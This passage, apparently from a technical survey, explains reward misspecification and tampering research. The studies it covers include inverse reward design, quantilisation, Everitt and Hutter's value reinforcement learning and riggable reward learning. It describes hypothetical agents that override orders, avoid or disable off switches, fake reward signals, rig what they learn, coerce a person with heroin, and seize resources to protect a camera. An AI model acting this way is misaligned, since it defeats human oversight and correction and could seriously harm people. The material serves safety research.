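A robot that takes the proxy literally crosses the varnish. So does a robot that infers the true reward and maximises its expected value, though by a narrow margin. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that maximising expected reward is the same as planning with the average weights, which discards the uncertainty that the inference preserved. Their robot instead samples several sets of weights from its posterior and picks the route with the highest worst-case reward across them, so it takes the detour.

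### The Lavaland experiments

They tested this in Lavaland, a grid where a robot should reach a target quickly, keep off the grass and avoid lava. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass. The test maps were similar but had 5% lava, which the simulated designer had not considered. The experimenters counted how often the robot stepped on lava.

In the first version, the robot had a separate indicator for each terrain, including lava, so the problem was the same as with the varnish. A second version imitated reward hacking. Two sensors gave matching terrain readings throughout training, but on the test maps one classified lava as grass and the other classified it as the target. The robot could infer that a proxy based on either sensor would have served the designer equally well, so it headed for the square that both sensors identified as the target. In both versions, it stepped on lava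 less often than a robot that took the proxy literally.

The harder versions had no indicator for lava. The robot observed 50 numbers for each square, and their distribution depended on the terrain. The designer wanted rewards of 1 for the target, 0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass, and fitted them to 1,000 sample squares. When the proxy was a linear function of the raw numbers, the results were about as good as before. When a classifier first labelled each square as dirt, grass or target, all the methods did much worse. The classifier sometimes labelled lava as a target, so the labels used in the robot's inference did not distinguish the two.

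These results show that the robot can be uncertain about the value of a feature nobody named, provided its data distinguish that feature from others and some linear weighting of the data expresses the true reward. If the robot saw terrain only as colour codes, probably no such weighting would exist. The simulated designer also made independent, random errors, whereas real designers may consistently overlook the same things.

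More test environments reduce doubt about the true reward. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) has the designer write a separate reward function for each environment, and treats the functions as separate observations of one true reward. A designer who did this for a varnished home would have to write a reward function that worked there.

### When the robot misjudges the author

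The robot needs to know where the author tested the proxy. Suppose the robot wrongly believes that the tests included the varnished home, where a proxy could have sent it across the varnish or around it. If varnish were fragile, an author with β = 0.5 would almost never have accepted a proxy that sent the robot across it. The robot therefore mistakes the author's oversight for approval, and its probability that varnish is fragile falls from 10% to about one in 200 million.

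The robot can also be wrong about the options a person had. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, describe a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts with flashy packaging without noticing the larger, cheaper one. A robot that assumes the shopper compared the two will infer that the shopper likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

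In one set of experiments, simulated people demonstrated routes across grids containing lava, and the robot's loss was the true reward it gave up by assuming the wrong set of available routes. If the best route was available to the person, the average loss was close to zero. If it was not, the average loss was 0.23 when the robot's list included everything the person could have chosen. When the list also left out some of the person's real options, the loss averaged 2.06 and reached 24.7. In the worst cases, the person had chosen the better of two terrible routes, but every other route on the robot's list was better than the chosen one, so the robot concluded that the person liked long routes with plenty of lava, when the opposite was true.

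Freedman and colleagues suggest that a robot should err toward assuming a large set of options, which makes this reversal less likely. That seems sensible, but assuming too large a set can also do harm. In another test, the simulated person considered only routes that ended at the goal, but the robot assumed the person had also considered and rejected a route that stayed clear of the lava. The robot lost 0.67 because of that one extra option. All these tests used demonstrations, but an author choosing among proxies can overlook good options in the same way.

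A robot may remain unsure of a person's goal even when the person is perfectly rational and the robot models them correctly. Suppose an action is the only good one under goal A, but one of two equally good ones under goal B. If the robot starts by giving A and B equal probability and sees the person take that action, its probability for A rises only to two thirds. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) calls this an inference ceiling and links it to incorrigibility, a robot's failure to accept correction.

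### When to override an instruction

A robot that infers what people want will sometimes conclude that they have given it the wrong order. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a robot that receives an order at every step and may ignore it. If its owner has asked for mild detergent on the carpet thirty times and asks for bleach today, today's order is probably a mistake. The paper proves that the best inferring robot does at least as well on average as one that always obeys, and strictly better unless the person is perfectly rational. The robot eventually gains more by overriding orders when the person is more erratic, but it also takes longer to learn what that person wants.

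The proof assumes that the robot's model is correct. For example, the owner might usually want mild detergent because a baby crawls on the carpet, but order a stronger one today because the baby is away. A robot whose model leaves out the baby would take this good order for a mistake. In simulations with ten relevant features, robots whose models lacked some of them could do worse than blindly obedient robots. Robots whose models had extra, irrelevant features still gained from overriding orders, and were more obedient than robots with the correct model. Milli and colleagues therefore advise designers to include too many features rather than too few.

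They also propose a trial period. The robot obeys its first ten orders and, after each one, checks whether a model fitted to that order alone would have recommended the same action. A maximum-likelihood fit to one order will recommend the ordered action if any weights can justify it. Repeated failures therefore suggest that the model lacks a feature, and the robot should keep obeying. In the simulations, this test improved the results of robots with missing features and did not worsen the results of the others.

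Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, replies that errors in the robot's code can defeat such safeguards. (CIRL is cooperative inverse reinforcement learning.) In his example, the robot can take a safe action worth 1, or a risky one worth either 2 or −50 with equal probability. The person knows which value is correct. In one robot in ten, a programmer has typed a plus sign instead of a minus sign, so the robot calculates that the risky action is worth 2 or 54. Both numbers are greater than 1, so it takes the risky action whatever the person orders. In 5% of cases this loses 50, which reduces the average result by 2.5. The other cases add at most 1.9, so the average is negative and the person would be better off without the robot.

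Adding an off switch that the robot may ignore doesn't help, because the faulty robot has no incentive to obey it. If the programmers hard-code obedience to the switch, the person can order the safe action and then shut down any robot that disobeys, for an average result of 0.9. But a faulty robot will avoid the switch if it can. A large reward for shutting down makes the sound robots shut down too. A reward equal to what the robot would otherwise have received works if avoiding the switch has even a small disadvantage for the robot, but fails if it has a small advantage.

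The trial period has a similar weakness. Suppose the robot's code treats "use mild detergent" and "use bleach" as the same action, and uses bleach for both. During the trial it predicts its owner's orders perfectly, and afterwards it uses bleach every time. Carey concludes that shutdown should depend on a small module that engineers can verify and that works even if the rest of the model is wrong. The robot must also have no incentive to remove the module. He thinks such a design is feasible but does not supply one.

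Milli and colleagues agree that robots should err on the side of obedience for now, so the dispute is mainly about whether a robot can detect the flaws in its own model. Carey's example shows that it sometimes cannot. This matters most for shutdown orders, since wrongly obeying one usually means losing some work, while wrongly ignoring one may cause unlimited harm. There is still a good case for letting a robot correct obvious slips in everyday instructions.

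### Planning for the worst plausible reward

The robot that took the detour in the varnish example planned for the worst case. Such a robot's choices depend on where the zero point for its rewards is set, while those of a robot that maximises expected reward do not. If staying put counts as 0 under every set of weights, a very uncertain robot stays put, because any move looks bad under some of them. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues got better results by setting the zero at the average behaviour in training, so that a robot in doubt went back to that behaviour. They suspect this worked because their training and test maps were alike.

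Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, need no model of the author. They assume that the proxy has a known correlation ρ with the true reward as long as the agent follows a trusted *reference policy*. They then find the policy that does best under the worst reward function with that correlation. The improvement in true reward over the reference policy is at least

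ρE − √(1 − ρ²) × √(χ² − E²)

E is the new policy's gain in average proxy reward over the reference policy, and χ² measures how much the two policies differ in the share of time they spend on each state-action pair. Rewards are in units of their standard deviation under the reference policy.

With ρ = 0.6, a policy with E = 2 and χ² = 5 is guaranteed to improve the true reward by at least 1.2 − 0.8 = 0.4. A policy with E = 3 and χ² = 25 scores higher on the proxy, but its lower bound is 1.8 − 3.2 = −1.4, so it could be worse than the reference policy. The guarantee covers only places the reference policy sometimes visits. Elsewhere the true reward could be arbitrarily bad, so a worst-case planner would avoid the varnish here too.

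Liu and colleagues tested the method on traffic control, pandemic response, glucose monitoring, a tomato-watering game and a language model. It achieved better worst-case reward than an earlier method that optimised one proxy with a penalty for leaving the reference policy, and it remained competitive on the true reward. A variant that assumed the true reward was a weighted sum of known features did best when those features were the right ones, but did worse when the true reward depended on others. Because the correlation is unknown in practice, Liu and colleagues tried several values and kept the one with the best worst-case result. The chosen values ranged from 0.3 for traffic to 0.9 for glucose. The guarantee does not hold if a designer sets the correlation too high.

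*MONA* (2025), a paper on multi-step reward hacking, objects that a policy's distance from a safe policy need not correspond to its risk. For example, driving across the varnish once would change the robot's routine much less than a thorough but harmless reordering of its day.

Another approach is to give a reward less weight where there are signs of uncertainty. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (Singha, 2026) does this when several value estimates disagree, or when annotators disagree about the reward. The method reduced reward hacking by up to 93.6% in simulated tasks with simulated annotators. It assumes that rewards are most wrong where uncertainty is greatest. This often holds in unfamiliar situations, but value estimates trained on a stuck sensor may agree perfectly, and so will annotators who share a blind spot.

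Similar pessimism can apply when a system generates N candidate outputs and keeps the one with the highest predicted reward. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) proves that its cautious selection rule improves on this method, though only in a deliberately simplified model that it does not claim is realistic.

### Choosing at random among good options

In *quantilisation*, the agent picks at random from all the states whose signal is at least some threshold δ, instead of going to the state with the highest signal. The agent does not need to know which rewards are doubtful.

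Everitt and colleagues derive a guarantee for the same easy environments in which an evidential agent can do so badly, with at most q of the |S| states corrupt. Because high rewards are common there, at least (1 − δ)|S| states have a signal of δ or more. At worst, q of these are truly worth 0 and the rest are worth δ, so the agent's expected reward per step is at least

δ × (1 − q / ((1 − δ)|S|))

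A higher threshold promises more reward but leaves fewer sound states to dilute the corrupt ones. The best compromise is δ = 1 − √(q/|S|), which limits the long-run regret per step to

1 − (1 − √(q/|S|))²

If 0.1% of states are corrupt, this is about 0.06, whereas the evidential agent's regret could be close to 1. If two of ten states are corrupt, it is 0.69, compared with 0.9 for the evidential agent, so the protection weakens quickly as corruption becomes more common.

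Choosing at random helps because it counters the agent's tendency to seek out inflated signals. It would not help if faults were scattered at random.

Everitt and colleagues tested this on a grid of 25 squares. One square gave a signal of 1 but had a true reward of 0. There were one, two or four goal squares, each with a true reward of 0.9, and most other squares had a true reward of 0.1. The table shows the average true reward after a million steps, over 100 runs.

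| Agent | One goal | Two goals | Four goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Softmax Q-learning | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| Quantiliser, δ = 0.2 | 0.38 | 0.59 | 0.74 |
| Quantiliser, δ = 0.5 | 0.13 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Quantiliser, δ = 0.8 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.77 |

Q-learning spent nearly all its time on the corrupt square. The quantilisers did much better on average, but individual runs varied widely because each agent commits to one square, sometimes the wrong one. The formula gives a threshold of 0.8, which did best with four goals and worst with one. The formula assumes that at least a fifth of the squares are worth 0.8 or more, and a single goal square makes up far less than a fifth.

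The softmax agent also acts partly at random, choosing actions with higher estimated values more often. Everitt and colleagues explain why this protects it less than a quantiliser that picks among states. If many actions lead to one corrupt state and only one leads to a good state, an agent that picks among actions will usually end up in the corrupt state, while the quantiliser has an even chance of reaching the good one.

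The same problem arises when the agent chooses between whole routes. If fifty high-scoring routes all cross the varnish, picking one at random gives no protection. The general version of the quantiliser therefore looks for policies that earn their rewards in separate sets of states. This version needs far too much data and computation to be practical, and its guarantee weakens if the agent spends much of its time travelling. *MONA* adds that quantilisation needs a reliable distribution of returns, and that it is hard to tell what counts as good enough.

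Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, give a broader reason to limit optimisation. They consider an agent with a fixed reward function that scores only outcomes. An agent that acts at random is useless but mostly harmless, like an untrained humanoid robot that falls over. They prove that, under certain conditions, a sufficiently capable agent does catastrophically worse than a random one unless its reward function contains an impractically large amount of information about the true reward. They also prove that limiting the agent's capability by the right amount makes outcomes good as well as safe.

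But an agent that optimises less still has the same faulty reward, as the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) points out. The agent needs more information to correct the reward.

### Paying to ask

Suppose the house robot can ask its owner whether the varnish is fragile. If the owner says no, it crosses and gets a reward of −4; otherwise it goes round and gets −8. Its expected reward is 0.9 × (−4) + 0.1 × (−8) = −4.4, compared with −7.8 for its best choice without asking. It should therefore ask if doing so reduces its reward by less than 3.4.

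A strict worst-case planner would not give up any reward to ask a question. The detour already guarantees −8, and the worst possible answer would still leave the planner with −8, minus the reward it gave up to ask. A designer who wants a cautious robot to ask questions must therefore judge the questions by their expected benefit, even if the robot judges its other actions by the worst case.

The robot also has to choose what to ask. In *Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018), the system asks the designer to compare several reward functions, choosing the comparisons that should reveal most about the true reward. Even when all the functions in a comparison lead to imperfect behaviour, the designer's answer can show which trade-offs they prefer. The method did substantially better than ordinary inverse reward design in new environments, and it could infer more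 complicated true rewards from questions about simple linear functions.

*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) starts from a proxy reward function that is mostly right. The method trains an agent on the proxy, asks a person to compare the agent's behaviour with that of a reference policy, corrects the proxy only where it wrongly gave a high reward, and repeats. This directs the person's effort to the errors that the agent exploits. However, the agent must exhibit the bad behaviour before anyone can correct it, so the method suits simulators better than settings where that behaviour could do real damage.

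### Actions the robot can undo

If the robot can't ask, it may still be able to try something and stop if it goes wrong. Each trip across the varnish gains 4 if the varnish is sound and loses 34 if it is fragile. Suppose the robot has 100 trips to make, and the owner will tell it after the first one whether it did any harm. Let p be the probability that the varnish is fragile.

If the owner can easily restore the floor, a mistake costs 34 once. Trying the shortcut is worthwhile when

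(1 − p) × 4 × 100 > p × 34

which holds for any p below 0.92. If the damage is permanent and costs the owner 34 again on each of the 100 trips, the right-hand side is a hundred times larger, and p must be below 0.105. The probability of a mistake and its cost per trip are the same in both cases. The difference is that the robot can use what it learns only if it can still change course.

This argument depends on the owner's report, because a robot that relied on the proxy alone would keep crossing a ruined floor. The proxy scores varnish 0 whatever its condition. The robot must also be right about which actions it can undo. Everitt and colleagues' quantiliser moves at random until it has visited every state, which is acceptable only because their assumptions rule out traps. In a house with stairs and wet varnish, it might do serious damage before it had collected the rewards it would choose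 from.

Caution loses reward when the signal was right. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that a robot that avoids unfamiliar terrain will avoid a giant pot of gold as readily as lava. If the varnish is as tough as tile, the detour wastes 4 on every trip, or 400 over the hundred trips. A robot that never crosses the varnish and never asks about it will keep taking the detour, because it can't learn from the detour that the varnish was safe.

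## When inferring the true reward fails to remove the motive to tamper

If the house robot wants to cross the varnish, it can ask its owner whether that is safe or play itself a recording of the owner saying yes. A robot that maximises its reward signal has a motive to play the recording, but one that infers the true reward should not, because a recording it made itself contains no information about the varnish. This holds only if the robot accounts for having played the recording when it interprets the answer, and some designs for inferring a reward omit that step.

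### Learning a goal from a signal the agent can fake

Everitt and Hutter designed *value reinforcement learning* so that people could steer an agent with rewards, as in ordinary reinforcement learning, but the agent would care about the world and not about the rewards. The agent takes one action a, which leads to a state s. A *principal*, the person or program that judges the agent, has a utility function u* that the agent does not know. The principal looks at the state and issues the true reward r = u*(s), called the *inner reward*. As in the network described earlier, the state includes a *delusion function* that turns this reward into the signal r̂.

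The agent has two sets of beliefs. The first, B, is an ordinary world model, which predicts the state that each action leads to and the signal that the agent will receive there. The second, C, gives a probability to each candidate utility function. When a signal arrives, the agent rules out every function that disagrees with it:

C(u | s, r̂) ∝ C(u) if u(s) = r̂, and 0 otherwise

This is the agent's observation model for the reward, and it assumes an intact channel even in states where B predicts a broken one.

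The value of an action is the expected utility of the resulting state, according to the beliefs that the agent will hold once it has seen the signal:

V(a) = sum over s, r̂ and u of B(s | a) × B(r̂ | s) × C(u | s, r̂) × u(s)

V(a) in this formula is just the expected signal, even though the formula appears to score the state of the world. Every utility function that remains after the update gives s a utility of exactly r̂, so the average of u(s) over those functions is also r̂. As long as some candidate function fits the signal, the agent therefore values its actions exactly as a plain reward maximiser would.

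### Losing at chess on purpose

Everitt and Hutter illustrate the problem with a chess player that can reach a neutral position or lose the game. In either case, it can alter its reward channel in any way. The player considers two utility functions, and the more probable one is correct.

| Utility function | Prior probability | Neutral position | Lost game |
|---|---|---|---|
| u₁, losing is bad | 2/3 | 0 | −1 |
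| u₂, losing is good | 1/3 | 0 | 1 |

The neutral position is worth 0 under both functions, and an honest loss is worth 2/3 × (−1) + 1/3 × 1 = −1/3, so the agent should choose the neutral position. But if it loses and also fixes the signal at 1, it becomes certain of u₂, because only u₂ gives a lost game a utility of 1. It then values the loss at 1, so it loses on purpose. It cannot get the same result from the neutral position, where neither function allows a reward of 1.

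An agent whose observation model includes its own interference, however, learns nothing from a signal it has fixed at 1. It will read 1 whichever utility function the principal has, so Bayes' rule leaves the probabilities at 2/3 and 1/3. The loss is still worth −1/3, so faking the signal has gained the agent nothing.

The general rule is *conservation of expected evidence*. For any action a,

sum over r̂ of P(r̂ | a) × P(u | r̂, a) = P(u)

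The left side is the agent's average belief in u after it sees the signal, weighted by how likely it thinks each signal is. By the rules of probability, this average equals P(u | a), which equals P(u) because the agent's action does not change which utility function the principal has. An agent can expect to learn something, but not that u₂ in particular is correct. In Everitt and Hutter's comparison, seeing milk in the fridge is evidence that the fridge contains milk, but deciding to open it is not.

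The house robot assigns a 0.1 probability to the house being clean. If it reads an intact sensor, it has a 10% chance of becoming certain that the house is clean and a 90% chance of becoming certain that it is dirty, so its expected estimate is still 0.1. If it first jams the sensor at 1, its estimate stays at 0.1. It can raise its expected estimate only by cleaning something.

The chess player breaks this rule because it predicts the signal with one model and interprets it with another. After a faked loss, a signal of 1 is certain under B but has a probability of only 1/3 under C. The agent can therefore predict that its belief in u₂ will jump from 1/3 to 1, and plan for it.

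### A constraint in place of the missing model

A single model of both the utility function and the channel would remove the mismatch, but Everitt and Hutter thought it too hard to specify. Their substitute is to forbid any action that would make B and C disagree. The agent may take an action only if, in every state the action might lead to,

B(r̂ | s) = C(r̂ | s) for every signal r̂

where C(r̂ | s) is the total prior probability of the utility functions that give s a utility of r̂. An honest loss passes, because both models give a 2/3 chance of −1 and a 1/3 chance of 1. The faked loss fails, because the models give a signal of 1 probabilities of 1 and 1/3. The designer doesn't have to list the actions that count as tampering, and the agent doesn't have to recognise them.

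Everitt and Hutter prove that, for an agent that obeys this constraint, the value of an action becomes

V(a) = sum over s and u of B(s | a) × C(u) × u(s)

When B and C agree, the agent's average belief after the signal equals its belief before, so it can judge each state by its current beliefs, without reference to the signal. The chess player values a loss at −1/3 and chooses the neutral position.

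If a designer programmed the agent to maximise this last formula over many steps, the agent would use its current beliefs at each step and foresee that its later self might learn something and pursue a different goal. It would then have a reason to avoid learning, or even to disable its ability to learn. The constrained agent avoids this problem because it is designed to score each state by the beliefs it will have after the signal.

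The theorem requires that B and C agree wherever the channel is intact and that at least one action satisfy the constraint. To obtain C from B, Everitt and Hutter suggest that the designer pick a few states in which the channel certainly works and solve for the prior that reproduces B's predictions there. In the chess example, B assigns probability 2/3 to a signal of −1 after an honest loss, so C(u₁) must be 2/3. The neutral position would not help determine C(u₁), because both utility functions give it 0. Their conclusion that the agent will also learn the *correct* utility function depends on their earlier assumption that the channel stays intact unless the agent deliberately interferes with it.

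Some faults can pass the test. Suppose the agent gave u₁ and u₂ equal probability, and a fault swapped 1 and −1. In a lost game, the agent would expect each signal half the time with or without the swap, so B and C would agree. The agent would have no motive to cause this fault, but if it did so by accident, it would learn the opposite of the truth. (Everitt and Hutter's worked example lists the swap as permissible even with priors of 2/3 and 1/3. By their own definition it fails in the lost game, since B then gives a signal of 1 a probability of 2/3 and C gives it 1/3.)

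Exact equality is also hard to achieve, because two learned models will rarely give identical probabilities. If the designer let the probabilities differ by up to 0.1, the chess player could tamper just enough to raise the value of a loss from −0.33 to −0.13. It would still prefer the neutral position, but if the options were closer in value, it might prefer to tamper. Everitt and Hutter leave open how far the probabilities can differ before the result fails.

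The toy problem used to test the design had 20 states, one for each combination of five situations and four channels. One channel was intact, one reversed the sign of every reward, one always reported −3 and one always reported 3. There were seven reward levels, from −3 to 3, and ten candidate utility functions, and the agent could go straight to any state. A reward maximiser always chose a state whose channel reported 3. The constrained agent recovered its prior accurately from two states with intact channels, and under most settings the constraint allowed it to choose only such states.

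The experiment confirms the algebra but little else. Everitt and Hutter built B from a formula that specified exactly how each channel altered the reward, which they expect real designers not to know. A real agent would have to learn B, and might learn it badly. The agent in the theorem also acts only once, so it can't use what it learns.

### Rigged learning

An agent that keeps acting after it has learned its goal has another reason to care what it learns. In *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) study agents that learn a reward function while pursuing it. They call a learning process *uninfluenceable* if facts about the world determine which reward function is correct and the agent can only discover it. They call it *riggable* if the agent's behaviour can change the reward function it learns on average.

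Their example is a child who asks a parent whether to become a banker or a doctor, and accepts the first answer as final. Banking is the easier goal and earns a reward of 10, compared with 1 for medicine. If the parents are sure to agree, the process is uninfluenceable, because asking either one reveals what both think. If the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", the process is riggable, because the child can determine the answer by choosing which parent to ask.

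A child who can rig the process may even accept a guaranteed loss. Suppose that asking the mother lowers the reward by 1, whichever career is right. The child would get 9 by asking the mother and becoming a banker, or 1 by asking the father and becoming a doctor, so the child asks the mother. Yet asking the father would have given 1 more under either reward function. Armstrong and colleagues prove that an agent never accepts such a loss if its learning process is unriggable. They also prove that, for every riggable process, some relabelling of the reward functions would lead the agent to accept one.

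They then trained agents on a small grid that contained both parents, a pile of money worth 10 to a banker and a stethoscope worth 1 to a doctor. Each step reduced the reward by 0.1. An agent that had asked neither parent scored its results by the average of the two reward functions. The table compares this agent with one whose designers had decided in advance that the mother's answer was correct.

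| Answers the agent expects | What the agent does | Reward by its own reckoning | Reward by the mother's answer | Reward if the designers settle the question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Visits the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | Asks nobody and takes the money | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Either answer from each, independently | Asks the father, who is nearer, and obeys him | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
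| The same answer from both, but either is possible | Asks the father and obeys him | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

In the first row, the agent already knows what the mother will say but must hear it before the answer counts, so it wastes four steps. In the second, it knows that it would hear "doctor" and avoids the conversation, because the money counts for half of 10 as long as it has not asked.

In the third row, the agent has an even chance of hearing "banker" whichever parent it asks, so it can't push the average in either direction and the process is *unriggable*. But when the parents disagree, the right career depends on whom the agent asks and not on any fact about the world, so the process is still influenceable. Armstrong and colleagues show how much harm this can do with another chess example. A coin toss decides whether the agent plays white or black, and the agent gets a reward if its side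 wins. Before the toss, it can choose to reverse the reward. After a reversal, each colour still has an even chance of being the one the agent wants to win, so the average doesn't change. But the agent is rewarded for losing, which is much easier than winning, so it chooses to reverse the reward.

Everitt and Hutter's constraint is also a condition on averages, because it requires the agent's expected belief in each utility function to equal its present belief. The coin example suggests that a version for agents that act repeatedly would need a stronger condition. Armstrong and colleagues prove that, if the set of possible worlds is rich enough, every unriggable process matches some uninfluenceable one on average, but the matching process can be very odd. For the child with two independent parents, it could make the true reward 1.5 times the banker's reward minus half the doctor's when both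 parents say "banker".

They also show that any learning process can be made uninfluenceable by basing it on what the agent would have learned under some fixed policy. This requires designers to settle a great deal in advance. If people can modify the learning process while the agent runs, it is almost certainly riggable, but that is usually when people want to be able to correct the agent's goal.

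### Changing the person who supplies the evidence

An agent can treat its goal as a fixed fact, update by Bayes' rule and still do something that looks very much like rigging. In *Heroin model*, Armstrong describes an agent that can either force heroin on a person or leave them alone, and then watches what they do. If forced to take the drug, the person desperately seeks more. Otherwise, they mildly avoid it. The agent assumes that the person is rational and that nothing it does can change their preferences.

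At first, the agent has only a vague idea that people think heroin is bad, so it leaves the person alone. Then it learns how people react when someone has forced heroin on them and when nobody has. No simple preference explains both reactions, but a compound one does, in which the person strongly wants heroin if someone has forced it on them and mildly prefers to avoid it if nobody has. If the agent counts satisfying a strong desire as 2 and a mild one as 1, forcing heroin on the person is worth 2 and leaving them alone is worth 1, so the agent forces it on them.

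The agent's beliefs satisfy conservation of expected evidence, but its observation model wrongly treats the craving as a report of what the person wanted all along. A better model would allow that the drug overwrites the person's preferences, so craving after a forced dose would be no evidence about what they wanted before it. The person is part of the reward channel here, and heroin does to them what water did to the shower sensor. More data about people only makes the agent worse, because any behaviour looks rational under some sufficiently complicated preference, so no observation can refute the assumption that the person is rational.

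A critic replied under the post that the outcome is less certain than Armstrong suggests. The person never chooses whether the agent will force heroin on them, so their behaviour cannot show how good that branch is compared with the other. If we subtract 1,000 from every reward that follows a forced dose, the compound preference still predicts the same actions, but the agent now leaves the person alone. Armstrong had assumed that strong seeking indicates a high reward. The critic asked why it should not indicate a very low reward for going without, and Armstrong granted the point. The agent's data therefore neither commit it to forcing heroin on the person nor rule that out. Its decision depends on how it scales rewards in one branch against those in the other, which the designers may never have considered.

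Everitt had made a similar argument in *CIRL Wireheading* (2017), with the example of the agent whose sensory fault makes it misread a person's attempts to leave a state. In a comment on the post, Armstrong suggested that a person who acts against their own preferences would make a better example. Everitt agreed that drugs or propaganda would fit much the same model, but he preferred an example that did not need an irrational person.

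In defence of this family of methods, the AI researcher Rohin Shah argues that the best policy in cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, also known as an assistance game, cannot rig the agent's learning. The reward is fixed by construction, so the best policy must conserve expected evidence. Armstrong answers in *Reward functions and updating assumptions can hide a multitude of sins* that some fixed reward functions favour the same behaviour anyway. For example, an operation may be good for a patient only if the patient consents, and an agent that maximises such a reward will work hard to get consent. Shah replied that he had never claimed that assistance games were automatically safe. A bad prior or update rule will make the agent behave badly, but he attributes this to the assumptions rather than to rigged learning.

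By the end, the two disagreed mainly about what to call the failure. Both acknowledge that writing an observation model for human behaviour is the harder problem. If a diner orders the same dish repeatedly, that is good evidence that they like it, unless they owe money to a mobster who owns the restaurant. Armstrong also imagines someone who feels sick at the thought of strawberries but would come to love them after a few tries. Most people would let an agent talk this person into trying a strawberry but not heroin, although the person would end up endorsing what the agent did in both cases. An agent can draw that distinction only if its model includes some human judgement about which influences are acceptable.

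### Testing what the reward follows

All these failures involve a flawed observation model. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) argue in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* that a capable agent may start tampering even if its rewards have been accurate so far, because accurate rewards fit two explanations equally well.

In The Conversation's *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback*, Cohen and Hutter explain this with a magic box that displays a number from 0 to 1 for how good the world is. A camera reads the number and passes it to the agent as its reward. Every past reward has matched both the number on the box and the number the camera saw. An agent that wants more reward needs to know which of the two its future rewards will follow. It can find out by holding a piece of paper with a different number in front of the camera.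 The reward then matches the paper, so the agent rejects the hypothesis that reward follows the box and focuses on maximizing the number the camera sees.

Such an agent would never be finished, because it could always slightly raise the probability that the camera will keep recording a 1. It could use all available energy, if only to protect the camera from asteroids, cosmic rays and people. Cohen and Hutter conclude that a sufficiently capable agent of this kind would leave people without the energy they need to survive.

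One of the argument's six assumptions is that an advanced agent will form hypotheses about its environment at least as well as a person does, so it will think of the camera. Critics object that a trained agent may have no interest in its reward, just as a person may refuse a drug they know would feel wonderful. Cohen answers that an agent that never tested rival explanations of its reward would fail at some tasks. In an unfamiliar video game, for instance, it has to discover what earns points. A capable agent must therefore be able to investigate a score, but it might do so in games and never investigate its own sensors. Experiments are needed to determine whether trained networks pursue reward at all.

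The argument also assumes that the agent weighs the costs and benefits of learning sensibly. Designers can break this assumption on purpose. A pessimistic agent that plans for the worst case sees no benefit in a risky test, and a quantiliser doesn't look for the best plan. Cohen accepts both as possible ways to avoid the problem, but worries that quantilisation would limit what an agent could do.

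A more contestable assumption is that the agent will not start with a strong bias against the camera hypothesis. A program that has only seen chessboards could have such a bias, because "I get a reward for winning" is a far simpler theory than one that describes the Earth, a computer on it and the memory cell that stores the result. Cohen accepts this, but expects that agents doing useful work in the real world will need detailed models of it, which will already include computers and cameras. Adding the camera hypothesis to such a model takes little extra description.

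The test must also be cheap. Suppose that honest work earns the agent 0.8 per step, that the test takes one step and earns nothing, and that the agent gives the camera hypothesis a probability of 0.1. If that hypothesis is true, the agent can earn 1 per step from then on. With T steps left, the test is worthwhile when

0.1 × (1 − 0.8) × (T − 1) > 0.8

which means when T is greater than 41. An agent that plans ten steps ahead would not bother, but one that plans a thousand steps ahead would. Cohen and colleagues accordingly discuss *myopia*, or planning only for the near future, as a possible remedy. Simulations point the same way. Majha, Sarkar and Zagami (2019), in *Categorizing Wireheading in Partially Embedded Agents*, built small grids with a tile that replaced the agent's reward signal with an enormous number. Their agents sometimes missed the opportunity, but took it consistently once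 they planned far enough ahead. A short horizon has an obvious cost, since many of the tasks that people would like to hand to an agent take a long time.

Another assumption is that if no theoretical argument rules out a feat, an agent with enough possible actions can probably achieve it. Cohen proposes breaking this assumption by sealing a short-sighted agent in a room with its human operator and ending the episode if anything threatens to breach the seal. Nothing the agent did outside the room could then affect its reward before the episode ended. He expects few developers to go to this trouble unless the law requires it.

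The last assumption is that a sufficiently advanced agent will beat a weaker opponent at any game it can win. This assumption makes tampering catastrophic, because the agent and humanity would be competing for the same resources. It is close to true by definition, since Cohen applies the argument only to agents capable enough to take over the world. Someone who doubts that such agents will ever exist can accept the rest of the argument and still not be worried.

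### Whether the argument reaches an agent that infers its reward

By putting the paper in front of the camera, an agent can learn what causes the reading. An agent that maximises the reading needs to know nothing more. An agent that treats the reading as evidence must also ask what it was supposed to measure. If its observation model covers the camera, it will attribute the number to the paper and learn nothing about how good the world is. It can be open to any hypothesis about how the camera works and still have no desire to fool it. Cohen's argument that a capable agent must take the camera hypothesis seriously seems much stronger for predictions about readings than for beliefs about what is valuable.

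But the camera hypothesis has a counterpart among the possible goals. Cohen and colleagues point out that when people send a large reward to show they are satisfied, the agent may conclude that sending the reward is what satisfied them, and no observation can refute this. Everitt and Hutter had found the same gap in their own theorem. Their constraint doesn't protect against a candidate utility function that equals the signal itself, because that function matches every signal, whether or not the agent has tampered.

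The outcome then depends on the prior. Suppose the house robot assigns a probability of 0.01 to the hypothesis that its owner cares about the sensor reading, and 0.99 to the hypothesis that the owner cares about clean floors. Scrubbing is worth 0.8 under both. The shower is worth 1 under the first and 0 under the second, so its expected value is 0.01 and the robot scrubs. It would switch only if the first probability rose above 0.8. No experience will raise that probability, because the two hypotheses predict the same readings after every action. This protection requires a limit on what a high reading could be worth. If the robot thought that its owner might value one perfect reading as much as a thousand clean houses, a probability of 0.01 would be enough to make it choose the shower.

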